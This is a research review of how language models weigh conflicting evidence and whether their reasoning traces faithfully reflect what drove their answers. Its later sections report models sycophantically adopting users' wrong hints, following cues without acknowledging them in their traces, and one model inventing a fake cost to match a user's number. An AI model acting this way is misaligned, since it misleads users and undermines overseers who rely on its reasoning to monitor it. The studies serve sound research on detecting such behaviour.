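In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Weihan Li and three colleagues showed models two sets of results from tossing a coin with an unknown bias: earlier tosses, then new ones. A set with more tosses is a more reliable source. The models had to give either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads.

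The prediction alone doesn't show how much evidence a model thinks it has. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more than the second. The researchers therefore measured the weight of the earlier tosses as the number of new tosses they were worth to the model. They fitted the model's answers, expressed as probabilities, to the equation

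answer = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ

Here π is the share of heads in the earlier tosses, κ is the share of heads in the new ones, and *c* is a constant. The slope *a* is how far the answer moves when π changes, and *S* is how far it moves when κ changes. If there are *m* new tosses, the weight *w* of the earlier ones is

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

For an ideal observer, *w* equals the actual number of earlier tosses. Suppose there are 64 earlier tosses and 16 new ones, and the observer starts with a uniform prior over the possible biases. The predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). If 4 of the new tosses are heads, the prediction is 53/82 (65%) with 48 heads in the earlier tosses and 21/82 (26%) with 16. A change of 0.5 in π therefore changes the prediction by 32/82, so *a* is 64/82. The same calculation for the new tosses gives *S* = 16/82, so *w* is 16 × 64/16, or 64.

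Using a ratio also accounts for models whose estimates stay too close to 50%. If a model pulled every estimate halfway toward 50%, *a* and *S* would both halve and *w* would still be 64. The weights in the delivery example are shares of the total. On that scale, a *w* of 64 against 16 new tosses is 64/80, or 0.8.

The earlier tosses came either as a record, which listed every result in order, or as a summary, which gave only the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. When nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters answered directly, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses in a record and 9 to 151 in a summary. The weights did not get closer to 64 as model size increased. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest, gave the summary the weight of 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads and 25 when asked about the next toss.

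The weights also responded poorly to the amount of evidence. When the number of tosses in a summary rose from 8 to 64, the summary's weight changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5 in the three smallest models, depending on the model and question. In Qwen3.8-27B it rose 15-fold, almost twice as much as it should have.

Some newer commercial models did much better. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon valued 64 tosses at 58 to 64, whether they were given as a record or a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol valued a record at 67 to 72 but a summary at 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 valued both at 66, though its reasoning can't be switched off and it usually reasoned briefly before answering.

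### Written counts and miscounts

The researchers then let three of the open models reason before answering the question about the next toss. When these models had answered directly, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 tosses when shown a record and 16 to 107 when shown a summary. After reasoning, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form and 16 tosses the weight of 15 or 16, so four times as much evidence now carried about four times the weight.

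In 94 to 99% of traces, the models wrote down the numbers of heads and tails in the earlier tosses, added the new ones, and calculated a single proportion from the total. This method automatically gives each toss equal weight.

The models were most likely to go wrong when counting a long record. In one trace, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. For records of 64 tosses, 64 to 79% of answers matched the true counts, compared with 94 to 99% for summaries. When a miscount would change the answer, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that matched its written count in 179 of 183 traces, and Qwen3-32B did so in 33 of 38, even though the correct record was still in the prompt.

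Reasoning therefore improved the models' use of the evidence by making them depend on what they had written. The two effects are hard to separate, because the written total gives the old tosses their proper weight. Relying on the total is also reasonable if most miscounts are as small as the one in the example, since the same models weighed the record badly when they answered directly. But little prevents a large miscount from distorting the final answer.

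These miscounts are natural conflicts between a trace and its evidence. But nobody edited the counts, so the study doesn't show what the models would have done with a different number in the same trace. The traces also nearly always contained the final percentage, so the models may have copied it when answering without using the counts again.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found a similar improvement with letters. Seven models saw a sequence of letters, one per turn, and had to say which of two letters had appeared more often, so every occurrence should have counted equally. When the models answered directly, the last few letters influenced their answers far more than those in the middle, and they did little better than guessing. When they reasoned first, they gave nearly equal weight to letters throughout the sequence.

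In the final step, the models still paid most attention to the first and last of the original letters. In several traces that Xue and colleagues examined closely, some attention also went to the counts the model had written. This fits the coin results, though attention to a count doesn't prove that the count determined the answer.

### Sources with good and bad track records

Counting observations works when they are all equally reliable. Documents and reasoning traces usually have no such count, so a model has to judge their reliability in some other way, for example from how often similar sources have been right.

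The coin study also varied the reliability of the evidence. In some prompts, a source reported the coin's probability of heads, and the prompt stated that the source's past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. If an inaccurate report carries no information, an ideal observer's estimate before any tosses should move by 0.95 points for each one-point change in the 95% source's report, and by 0.55 points for the 55% source's. Qwen3-32B's estimate moved by 0.99 and 0.82 points, so it discounted the less reliable source, but too little. Gemma-3-27B's estimate moved by 1.00 point for both sources.

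The models had agreed on how to add counts, but even with reasoning, they chose different rules for judging the source of these reports. After 16 new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B used only the tosses in 54% of traces. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B mixed the report with the tosses about as often as it ignored the report.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used 500 invented scenarios to test how sources' track records affect which one a model believes. In each scenario, two sources made opposite claims, for example about where an object was. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers swapped the two histories, kept everything else the same, and measured how often the model's choice changed with them. In a separate request, they asked the model which source had the better history.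 The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
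| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All seven models could tell which source was better, but several hardly used this when choosing between claims. Taken at face value, the histories give the better source's claim a 7 in 8 chance of being right, because the other source is right only half the time and so its claim is no evidence either way. A model that always picks the more likely claim should therefore switch every time, a change of 100 points. Eight reports are a small sample, but even a cautious estimate from them favors the better source.

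The weak responses were partly due to prompting. Restating the relevant facts before the question raised the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts by source made almost no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65.0 points with the rule. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout.

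The test has only two levels of reliability, so it can't show whether trust rises gradually. A model that always picks the source with the better record would score 100 points even if it treated records of 7 in 8 and 5 in 8 alike.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models recognize when two reports come from the same observation. Adding a second speaker who only repeated the first speaker's report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 5.7 points. Giving the second speaker a separate observation changed them by a further 58.7 points. A trace written from a document is much like the repeated report, so a model with this skill could in principle avoid counting the document twice. Nobody seems to have tested whether models apply this skill to their own traces.

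### How reliable a source must be to help

In their tests of proposed answers, Kawada and Kellis did not tell the models how often the source was right. Instead, they used the models' responses to calculate how reliable a source would have to be for the model to benefit from consulting it:

minimum reliability = (*G* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

*G* is the model's accuracy without a proposal, *R* its accuracy after a correct one, and *W* its accuracy after a wrong one. On one group of problems, models were right 76.3% of the time on their own but only 22.4% of the time after a wrong proposal close to the true answer. If a correct proposal raised their accuracy to 95% (an invented figure), the source of the proposals would have to be right at least 74% of the time to improve overall accuracy.

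On problems the models almost never solved alone, wrong proposals close to the correct answer raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. A source that makes only such errors can therefore help a model on hard problems and harm it on easy ones.

The formula also works for a trace, with *G* as the accuracy without the trace. But it assumes that the model responds to a proposal the same way however reliable its source is, and a graded test has to check that assumption.

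Two sources with the same error rate can also mislead a model to different degrees. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most common wrong answer to a problem, then proposed that answer to the model. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for other wrong answers equally far from the truth. A model's reasoning traces are likely to contain its most common errors, so traces that are wrong 20% of the time may mislead it more than documents that are wrong equally often.

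For an ideal observer, the effects of two independent messages on the log-odds add up, and their order doesn't matter. In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic, the combined effect of two different messages proposing the same answer fell short of the sum of their separate effects by 39 to 71% of the first message's effect. Later messages also counted for more than earlier ones. The models largely discounted an exact repeat of a message, as they should.

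The models also failed to act on doubts they could express. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected every one of these solutions when it had to judge them separately, but then gave all of them as its answers when it had to solve the puzzles. As with the track records, asking a model whether a source is reliable doesn't show how much weight the model will give it.

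### Strong evidence and heavy weighting

A model may follow a source because the source gives clear evidence or because the model trusts that kind of source too much. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure the effect of each source alone before combining them.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, did this with 2,765 questions for which a passage and an image supported different answers. They replaced between 0 and 100% of the words in the passage with random ones and blurred the image, using six levels of each. They then described the model's preference between the two answers as

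log-odds with both = prior + *b*ₜ × text evidence + *b*ᵥ × image evidence

Each evidence term is the change in log-odds when the model sees only the text or only the image. An ideal observer with independent sources would have multipliers *b*ₜ and *b*ᵥ equal to 1.

The researchers fitted the multipliers on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the results for the other 25, in which both were. The predictions explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three small open models and 69% in a fourth. A rule that followed whichever source made the model more confident explained 45 to 61%. The models therefore seem to have blended the two sources, at least in their probabilities.

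Barua and colleagues also found that a model can follow the text more often than the image even though it gives the image a larger multiplier, because a clear passage is strong evidence. Traces usually state their conclusions plainly, so a model might likewise follow its trace in most conflicts without especially trusting its own reasoning.

Noise in the single-source measurements can shrink the multipliers. Suppose the true strength of the evidence varies across questions with a variance of 4, and each measurement adds an error with a variance of 1. The fitted multiplier then shrinks to 4/5 of its true value, so a model that weights its evidence correctly seems to underweight it. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, corrected for this by asking each question with the answer options in both orders and using the differences to estimate the noise. Even after the correction,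 all four models had multipliers below 1, at 0.61 to 0.78 for text and 0.59 to 0.90 for images.

### When sources disagree too much to combine

All these calculations assume that the sources are about the same thing. A ventriloquist's audience hears the voice as coming from the puppet because the moving mouth and the sound seem to have one cause. If the puppet were at the other end of the stage, the audience would probably hear the voice coming from the ventriloquist.

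In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) presented 19 people with a flash, a burst of noise, or both on each trial, each at one of five positions spaced 5 degrees apart. People reported where they saw the flash and where they heard the noise. They heard the noise as closer to the flash than it was, but this shift weakened when the two were farther apart.

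The researchers explained this with an ideal observer that doesn't know whether the two signals share a cause. It first calculates the probability *P* of a common cause from the distance between the signals, the noise in each sense, and how often such signals usually go together. Its estimate of the position of the sound is then

*P* × (combined estimate) + (1 − *P*) × (estimate from sound alone)

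With the average values that the researchers fitted to their subjects, the flash's effect on the estimated position of the sound can fall quickly with distance. If a person senses the sound straight ahead and the flash 5 degrees to one side, *P* is about 0.36, and the estimate moves about a third of the way to the flash. If the flash is 20 degrees away, *P* falls to 0.07, and the estimate moves only about 7% of the way.

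This model explained 97% of the variance in the pooled responses. If people had always combined the two signals, the pull would have been much stronger than it was. People often combine the signals partly at medium distances, as the review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* also reports, so the change is gradual. Körding and colleagues point out that a fixed weight can't fully describe an observer who combines signals this way.

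In the earlier delivery example, the document's errors had a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the trace's errors 5 minutes. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of about 11 minutes. A 20-minute gap could easily come from ordinary errors, so a weighted average makes sense. But a 60-minute gap almost certainly means something else went wrong, for example that the trace is about another run or an older version of the document, and the model should then choose one figure instead of averaging.

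Körding's subjects reported the flash and the noise separately, so they always knew which signal a question was about. Choosing is harder for a language model, which has to infer whether the trace or the document is out of date.

### A graded test for reasoning traces

No study seems to have varied the accuracy of reasoning traces in known steps and compared the weight models gave the traces with the weight an ideal observer would give them. Kumaran and colleagues came close, but they varied the reliability of the advice and not of the model's own earlier answer. Xie and Alanwar's ruler experiment did not include a trace.

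The missing experiment could use invented delivery runs, so that the true times are known. The model would first write its trace from 1, 4 or 16 tracker readings of a run, each with an error of about 20 minutes. The average of the readings would then have a standard deviation of 20, 10 or 5 minutes. The researchers would remove these readings and give the model a document with a different set of 1, 4 or 16 readings of the same run, equally accurate, so that the errors in the trace and the document are independent. The table shows the ideal weight on the trace for each combination, if the model averages the readings correctly.

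| Error in the document | Trace error of 5 minutes | Trace error of 10 minutes | Trace error of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 minutes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 minutes | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Models may be bad at averaging, so the researchers should calculate the final benchmark from measured errors. They need three baselines: answers from the document with unrelated text in place of the trace, answers from the trace with no document, and answers with neither, which show the model's prior. All three should use the same prompt format as the main test, with further reasoning turned off.

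The model also needs some way to tell how good the trace is. Without one, the best it can do is give all traces the same weight, so doing that would not be a mistake. In one version of the test, the trace would include the number of readings it used. In a second, the prompt would instead give the size of past errors in similar traces. A third version, with neither, would serve as a control.

For each combination in the table, the researchers would choose pairs in which the trace's figure is equal to the document's, or 7 or 40 minutes above or below it. The 7-minute gaps resemble ordinary disagreements, and the 40-minute gaps test whether the model stops combining the sources. An ideal observer would need a reason to stop, so the researchers could take 10% of the traces from other runs and tell the model that a trace sometimes comes from another run.

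Suppose the true times of different runs have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the document error is 10 minutes, and the trace error is 5 minutes. The ideal weight on the trace is then roughly 0.75 when the gap is 7 minutes, but less than 0.05 when the gap is 40 minutes. A model that always followed its trace would be nearly right when the gap is 7 minutes and badly wrong when it is 40.

This gives 45 conditions and, at 200 runs each, 9,000 answers per model. If answers vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, a weight calculated from one answer at a gap of 7 minutes has a standard deviation of 0.57. Averaging over 400 answers, 200 in each direction, reduces this to about 0.03, which is precise enough to tell neighboring cells of the table apart. A plot of the individual answers would show whether the model averages the two figures or copies one of them.

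Several additions would connect the results to the existing tests. The same traces could go in the thinking block or in a user message, with or without their final figure. Other traces could come from the document itself, which would require the formula for correlated errors. For questions with answers in words, the researchers could use traces that are wrong 5, 20 or 35% of the time, which should shift the log-odds by 2.9, 1.4 and 0.6. These traces should contain mistakes the model made on its own, because models readily accept their own typical errors.

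The main result would be the slope of the measured weights against the ideal ones. A slope near 0 with high weights throughout would mean that the model follows its trace regardless of how reliable the trace is. If the slope were near 1 when the trace mentions its readings but near 0 when the prompt only states past errors, the model would be judging the reasoning by its content and ignoring its track record. Several models treated the sources in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios in much the same way.

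## Reasoning written freely while sources disagree

In most of the tests so far, the researchers supplied the trace or had the model write it before they introduced the conflict. In ordinary use, the conflict is often in the prompt from the start. Suppose a user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is B," and the model would otherwise have answered C. The user's suggestion can influence what the model writes in the trace, so the trace is not a separate source of evidence.

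### Two routes from a source to an answer

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the probability that a model produces a trace R and an answer A to a question Q as a product:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The user's suggestion is part of Q, so it appears in both factors. It can change the trace the model writes, which can then change the answer. It can also change the answer even if the trace stays the same.

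A crossed design can separate these two routes if one trace was written with the suggestion in the prompt and the other without it. The probabilities below are invented.

| Prompt at the answer stage | Trace written without the suggestion | Trace written with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Without the suggestion | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| With the suggestion | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Adding the suggestion while keeping the original trace raises the model's probability of answering B by 0.15, which is the direct effect. Changing only the trace raises it by 0.50, which is the indirect effect. The total effect is 0.70, which is 0.05 more than the sum of the two because the suggestion has slightly more direct influence when the trace already supports B.

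This model relies heavily on its written reasoning, but the user's suggestion still changes its answer, mostly by changing that reasoning. Tests that supply the reasoning measure only P(A | Q, R), the probability of an answer given the question and the reasoning, so they would miss most of the suggestion's influence.

### Prior beliefs at both stages

A model's prior can also act through both routes. Wan and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions. They measured the prior from the probability a model gave each option when it answered without reasoning, and called it strong when one option had most of the probability. Four models more advanced than these then read each reasoning trace and voted on which option it supported, so the researchers could check separately whether the trace was right and whether the answer matched it.

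The most detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When the model strongly favored an option before reasoning, it wrote shorter reasoning traces with fewer reasons against the other options, and the traces more often supported the option it favored. As the model's initial confidence in a wrong option rose, its accuracy after reasoning fell, but its answers matched its traces about as often. Most of the additional errors therefore arose while the model was writing the trace.

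Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Their correlations fit that description, but a model whose prior was correct would also write a short trace that agreed with it. The trace and the answer may also agree only because the prior shaped both, as the altered activations did in Ou's experiment.

The researchers have better evidence about the answer stage from an experiment in which Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B read each other's traces. They kept only questions for which the trace supported a different option from the reader's prior and contained enough information to answer the question. The table shows how often the reader gave the answer the trace supported. SocialIQA is a set of questions about social situations.

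| Questions | Reader | Strong prior | Medium prior | Weak prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

In all four comparisons, readers with strong priors followed the trace least. The three groups contain different questions, so other differences between the groups may contribute to this result. An ideal observer with good reason to be confident would also be harder to persuade, so the table doesn't show that these models gave their priors too much weight.

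Wan and colleagues also predicted that reasoning would help more if the model did not have to recall the relevant facts, because its prior can influence which facts it recalls. They tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts. Adding those facts to the prompt increased the benefit of reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but for OLMo2-7B the benefit fell from 3.5 to 2.6 points.

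### When a misleading cue enters the trace

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading cue on 8,627 medical questions. An evidence cue was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and an answer cue just asserted that the same option was correct. The answer cue misled models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the evidence cue and 49% after the answer cue. The rates were 43% and 62% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and 63% and 73% for the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model (R1-14B).

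The researchers then examined how the cue's influence built up in 40 of R1-14B's traces, 20 for each kind of cue, in which the model reached the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence. At each cut, they appended the trace up to that point to the same question without the cue and sampled 30 answers. Because the cue was no longer in the prompt, it could affect these answers only by the indirect route, through the partial trace.

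The probability of the wrong option reached one half about a third of the way through the trace with evidence cues (median 0.35), but nearly three quarters of the way through with answer cues (median 0.72). A false clinical finding can shape the argument early because it gives the model something to reason from, which a bare assertion does not. With answer cues, for most of the trace, what the model had written was not enough to produce the wrong answer once the assertion was removed.

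The late rise may not be specific to answer cues, because any trace may become decisive only near its end, where it states a conclusion that the model can copy. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matching set of traces written without a cue. Such a control would need traces that reached an equally unlikely answer, because ordinary traces usually end with an option the model favored from the start. The 40 traces also came from one model, and only from questions where the cue raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 20 points.

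Two more studies find that a model's preference develops as it writes. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, read the internal states of three small open models at ten points in each trace. The models already leaned toward a suggested wrong answer before writing any text, but this preference could grow or reverse during the reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) identifies sentences at which models commit to the user's wrong answer, by removing a sentence and checking whether the reasoning then moves toward the correct answer.

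A model's initial lean still matters when it reasons freely. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Classifiers applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well at this as another language model that read the finished reasoning. Classifiers applied after the reasoning did even better, which is consistent with the reasoning adding to an existing lean.

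### When reasoning defeats a misleading cue

Reasoning can also protect a model from a misleading cue. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this with Tulu-3-8B, an open model with public versions from successive training stages. The cue was "I think the answer is X," where X was a wrong option. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, both directly and after reasoning. The table shows how often it switched to the wrong option.

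| Training stage | Questions | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After preference training | Arithmetic | 79% | 19% |
| After preference training | Knowledge | 88% | 63% |
| After final reinforcement learning | Arithmetic | 90% | 1% |
| After final reinforcement learning | Knowledge | 96% | 65% |

The model could answer both kinds of question correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer again from the question. An arithmetic trace derives a result from the numbers in the problem, regardless of what the user thinks. A trace about a historical fact mostly repeats recalled information, which had already failed to outweigh the user's suggestion when the model answered directly.

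These results cover 129 arithmetic and 111 knowledge trials in one 8-billion-parameter model. The program that extracted the final answers misread some traces that were cut off or contained corrections, but such errors are unlikely to account for a difference this large.

Making a model more confident doesn't seem to protect it from wrong suggestions the way a written calculation does. Gupta and colleagues altered models' activations to change their confidence in the correct answer, using 13 combinations of model and layer. Higher confidence went with less switching to the suggested answer in seven combinations and more in six. They also reduced the attention that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, paid to the suggestion. This removed 75% of the switching that a wrong suggestion caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct one added. A written calculation is more useful because the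 model can use it to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one.

Feng and colleagues found that reasoning usually helped in a wider set of models. When told that a Stanford professor favored a wrong answer, Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned a correct answer 83.9% of the time if it answered directly and 20.7% if it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned correct answers more often when it reasoned first (25.1%) than when it answered directly (16.0%). These figures combine mathematics and knowledge questions, so they don't show whether reasoning hurt Claude on both.

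Reasoning may make a model more likely to adopt a user's wrong belief when it is unsure of its own answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared three models' answers before and after the user stated a wrong belief. In all three, reasoning was associated with fewer changes from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more changes from an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one. Writing out its reasoning may let an unsure model build an argument for whatever the user suggested.

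A model can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes a problem where someone buys eight apples at $2 each and the prompt hints that the total is $19. GPT-5.1 calculated 16, noted that the user had 19, and added 3 for an "implicit cost" that appeared nowhere in the problem. The hint affected the answer only after the multiplication, when the model invented a step to reconcile its result with the user's number.

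### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

If a trace determines the answer, one might expect opposite answers to come from clearly different traces. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, looked for such differences in eight model configurations. The models answered factual questions alongside a document that gave a false answer. In one prompt, the user presented the document as a new source after the model had given its own answer. In the other, the user told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might be wrong.

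A model gave opposite answers under the two prompts in 71 cases. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning and measured how similar the remaining texts were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same. Texts about unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

In one case, the document claimed that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both times it wrote that Seki was an amateur astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. When it accepted the claim, it added that another person might have the same name.

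Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the reasoning displays what the model knows and has little to do with its decision. That seems too strong. The two prompts gave different instructions about which source to trust, so a model could reasonably recall the same facts and reach different answers. The phrases removed before the comparison were also the most likely to explain the choice, since they identified the source the model was using. And a single sentence about a second Tsutomu Seki barely affects a measure of overall similarity, even if that sentence decided the answer.

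GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar when its answers differed, by 0.132 on average, although this is based on 12 cases. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, the model cited specific facts when the user presented the document as a new source and admitted uncertainty when told to use its own knowledge. Among models that produce a separate internal trace, the traces for opposite answers were less similar (0.709) than the explanations shown to the user (0.787), and most of this gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

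### Whether the trace mentions the hint

The most common test of freely written reasoning checks whether a model's trace mentions a hint that changed its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and three colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar biasing features could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their main result was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Also in 2025, James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models mentioned influential hints more often than other models did.

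*CRoS* (2026) gives a clear recent version of the calculation. The hints suggest wrong answers, and the researchers use only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance. Then

acknowledgment rate = switches that the trace attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Young tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the six kinds of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time, and were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

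A keyword search by Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final responses are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning.

These rates depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. Young compared three automatic methods on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints from the user, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Small differences between models, or between studies with different scoring methods, are therefore not very informative.

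The kind of cue matters too. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that in the two models with visible reasoning, traces omitted the misleading cue 2 to 19% of the time, far less often than final responses did. The last column of the table shows how many of the responses that omitted the cue also gave the wrong answer it supported.

| Model | Cue | Responses that omitted the cue | Of these, gave the cued answer |
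|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Fabricated evidence | 10% | 9% |
| R1-14B | Bare assertion | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fabricated evidence | 54% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fabricated evidence | 52% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 87% | 61% |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A response counted as mentioning fabricated evidence if it restated the false claim, even as established fact. A model has to state a false finding to use it to justify a diagnosis, but it can repeat an asserted answer without saying where the answer came from. Linzmayer and Elhadad therefore measure whether the cue's content appears in the response, which is an easier standard to meet than stating that the cue changed the answer.

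Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter standard. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and counted a trace only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Such statements were less common in all 15 models when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They were also less common in these models when the preference had to be inferred from raw emails or notes than when a summary gave it directly. The average difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

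There may have been no decision to report in some of those traces. Between 43 and 58% of the answers matched the user's side of a two-sided preference, and about half would have matched by chance if every answer had taken a side. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the cue, but a model can also move to a firm position for reasons unrelated to the cue.

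They also report how often a model follows a cue silently, which is the rate at which it follows the cue multiplied by the share of those cases in which it doesn't state its decision to do so. Suppose one model follows a cue 50% of the time and acknowledges it in 80% of those cases, while another follows it 5% of the time and acknowledges it in 20%. The first has the better acknowledgment rate, but it silently follows the cue in 10% of all cases, while the second does so in 4%. Acknowledgment is a poor measure of influence, as are the explanations that models gave after Hao and colleagues inserted reasons into their thinking.

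### What silence about a hint means

Many researchers count a reasoning trace as unfaithful if a hint changed the model's answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that this confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A trace is a short summary of a very large computation, so it must leave out some of what affected the answer.

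The researchers first reproduced the usual result. They gave three small models hints from a Stanford professor, hidden metadata, or black squares marking an option. By the standard test, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful in every combination of model, question set and hint. But other tests often gave a different result. When the researchers replaced these traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so in those cases the trace had evidently affected the answer.

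Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many traces for each question to see whether the hint would appear in any of them. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces included it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor hint as a sign that many traces that omitted the hint were just incomplete.

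This argument is weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples even if most traces don't mention the hint. If only 13% of a model's traces mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 independent samples does is about 89%. The results for the other hints may be flat only because the models almost never mentioned them.

Their mediation analysis is more convincing. They measured each hint's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through the trace, using only traces that did not mention the hint. The professor hint had an indirect effect in all three models, so these traces carried some of its influence without mentioning it. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the three question sets for Llama-3-8B, but the direct effect was larger on two for Gemma-3-4B. The metadata hint, which stated the answer outright, mostly worked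 directly, while the black squares mostly worked through the trace.

The result for the metadata hint was different in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. The hint's indirect effect was negative, which means that the traces the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. The trace and the hint therefore conflicted when the model answered.

The model used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the tests with the three dots and with another method on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the results held. The indirect effects may come partly from copying, because a trace written after a hint often states the hinted answer.

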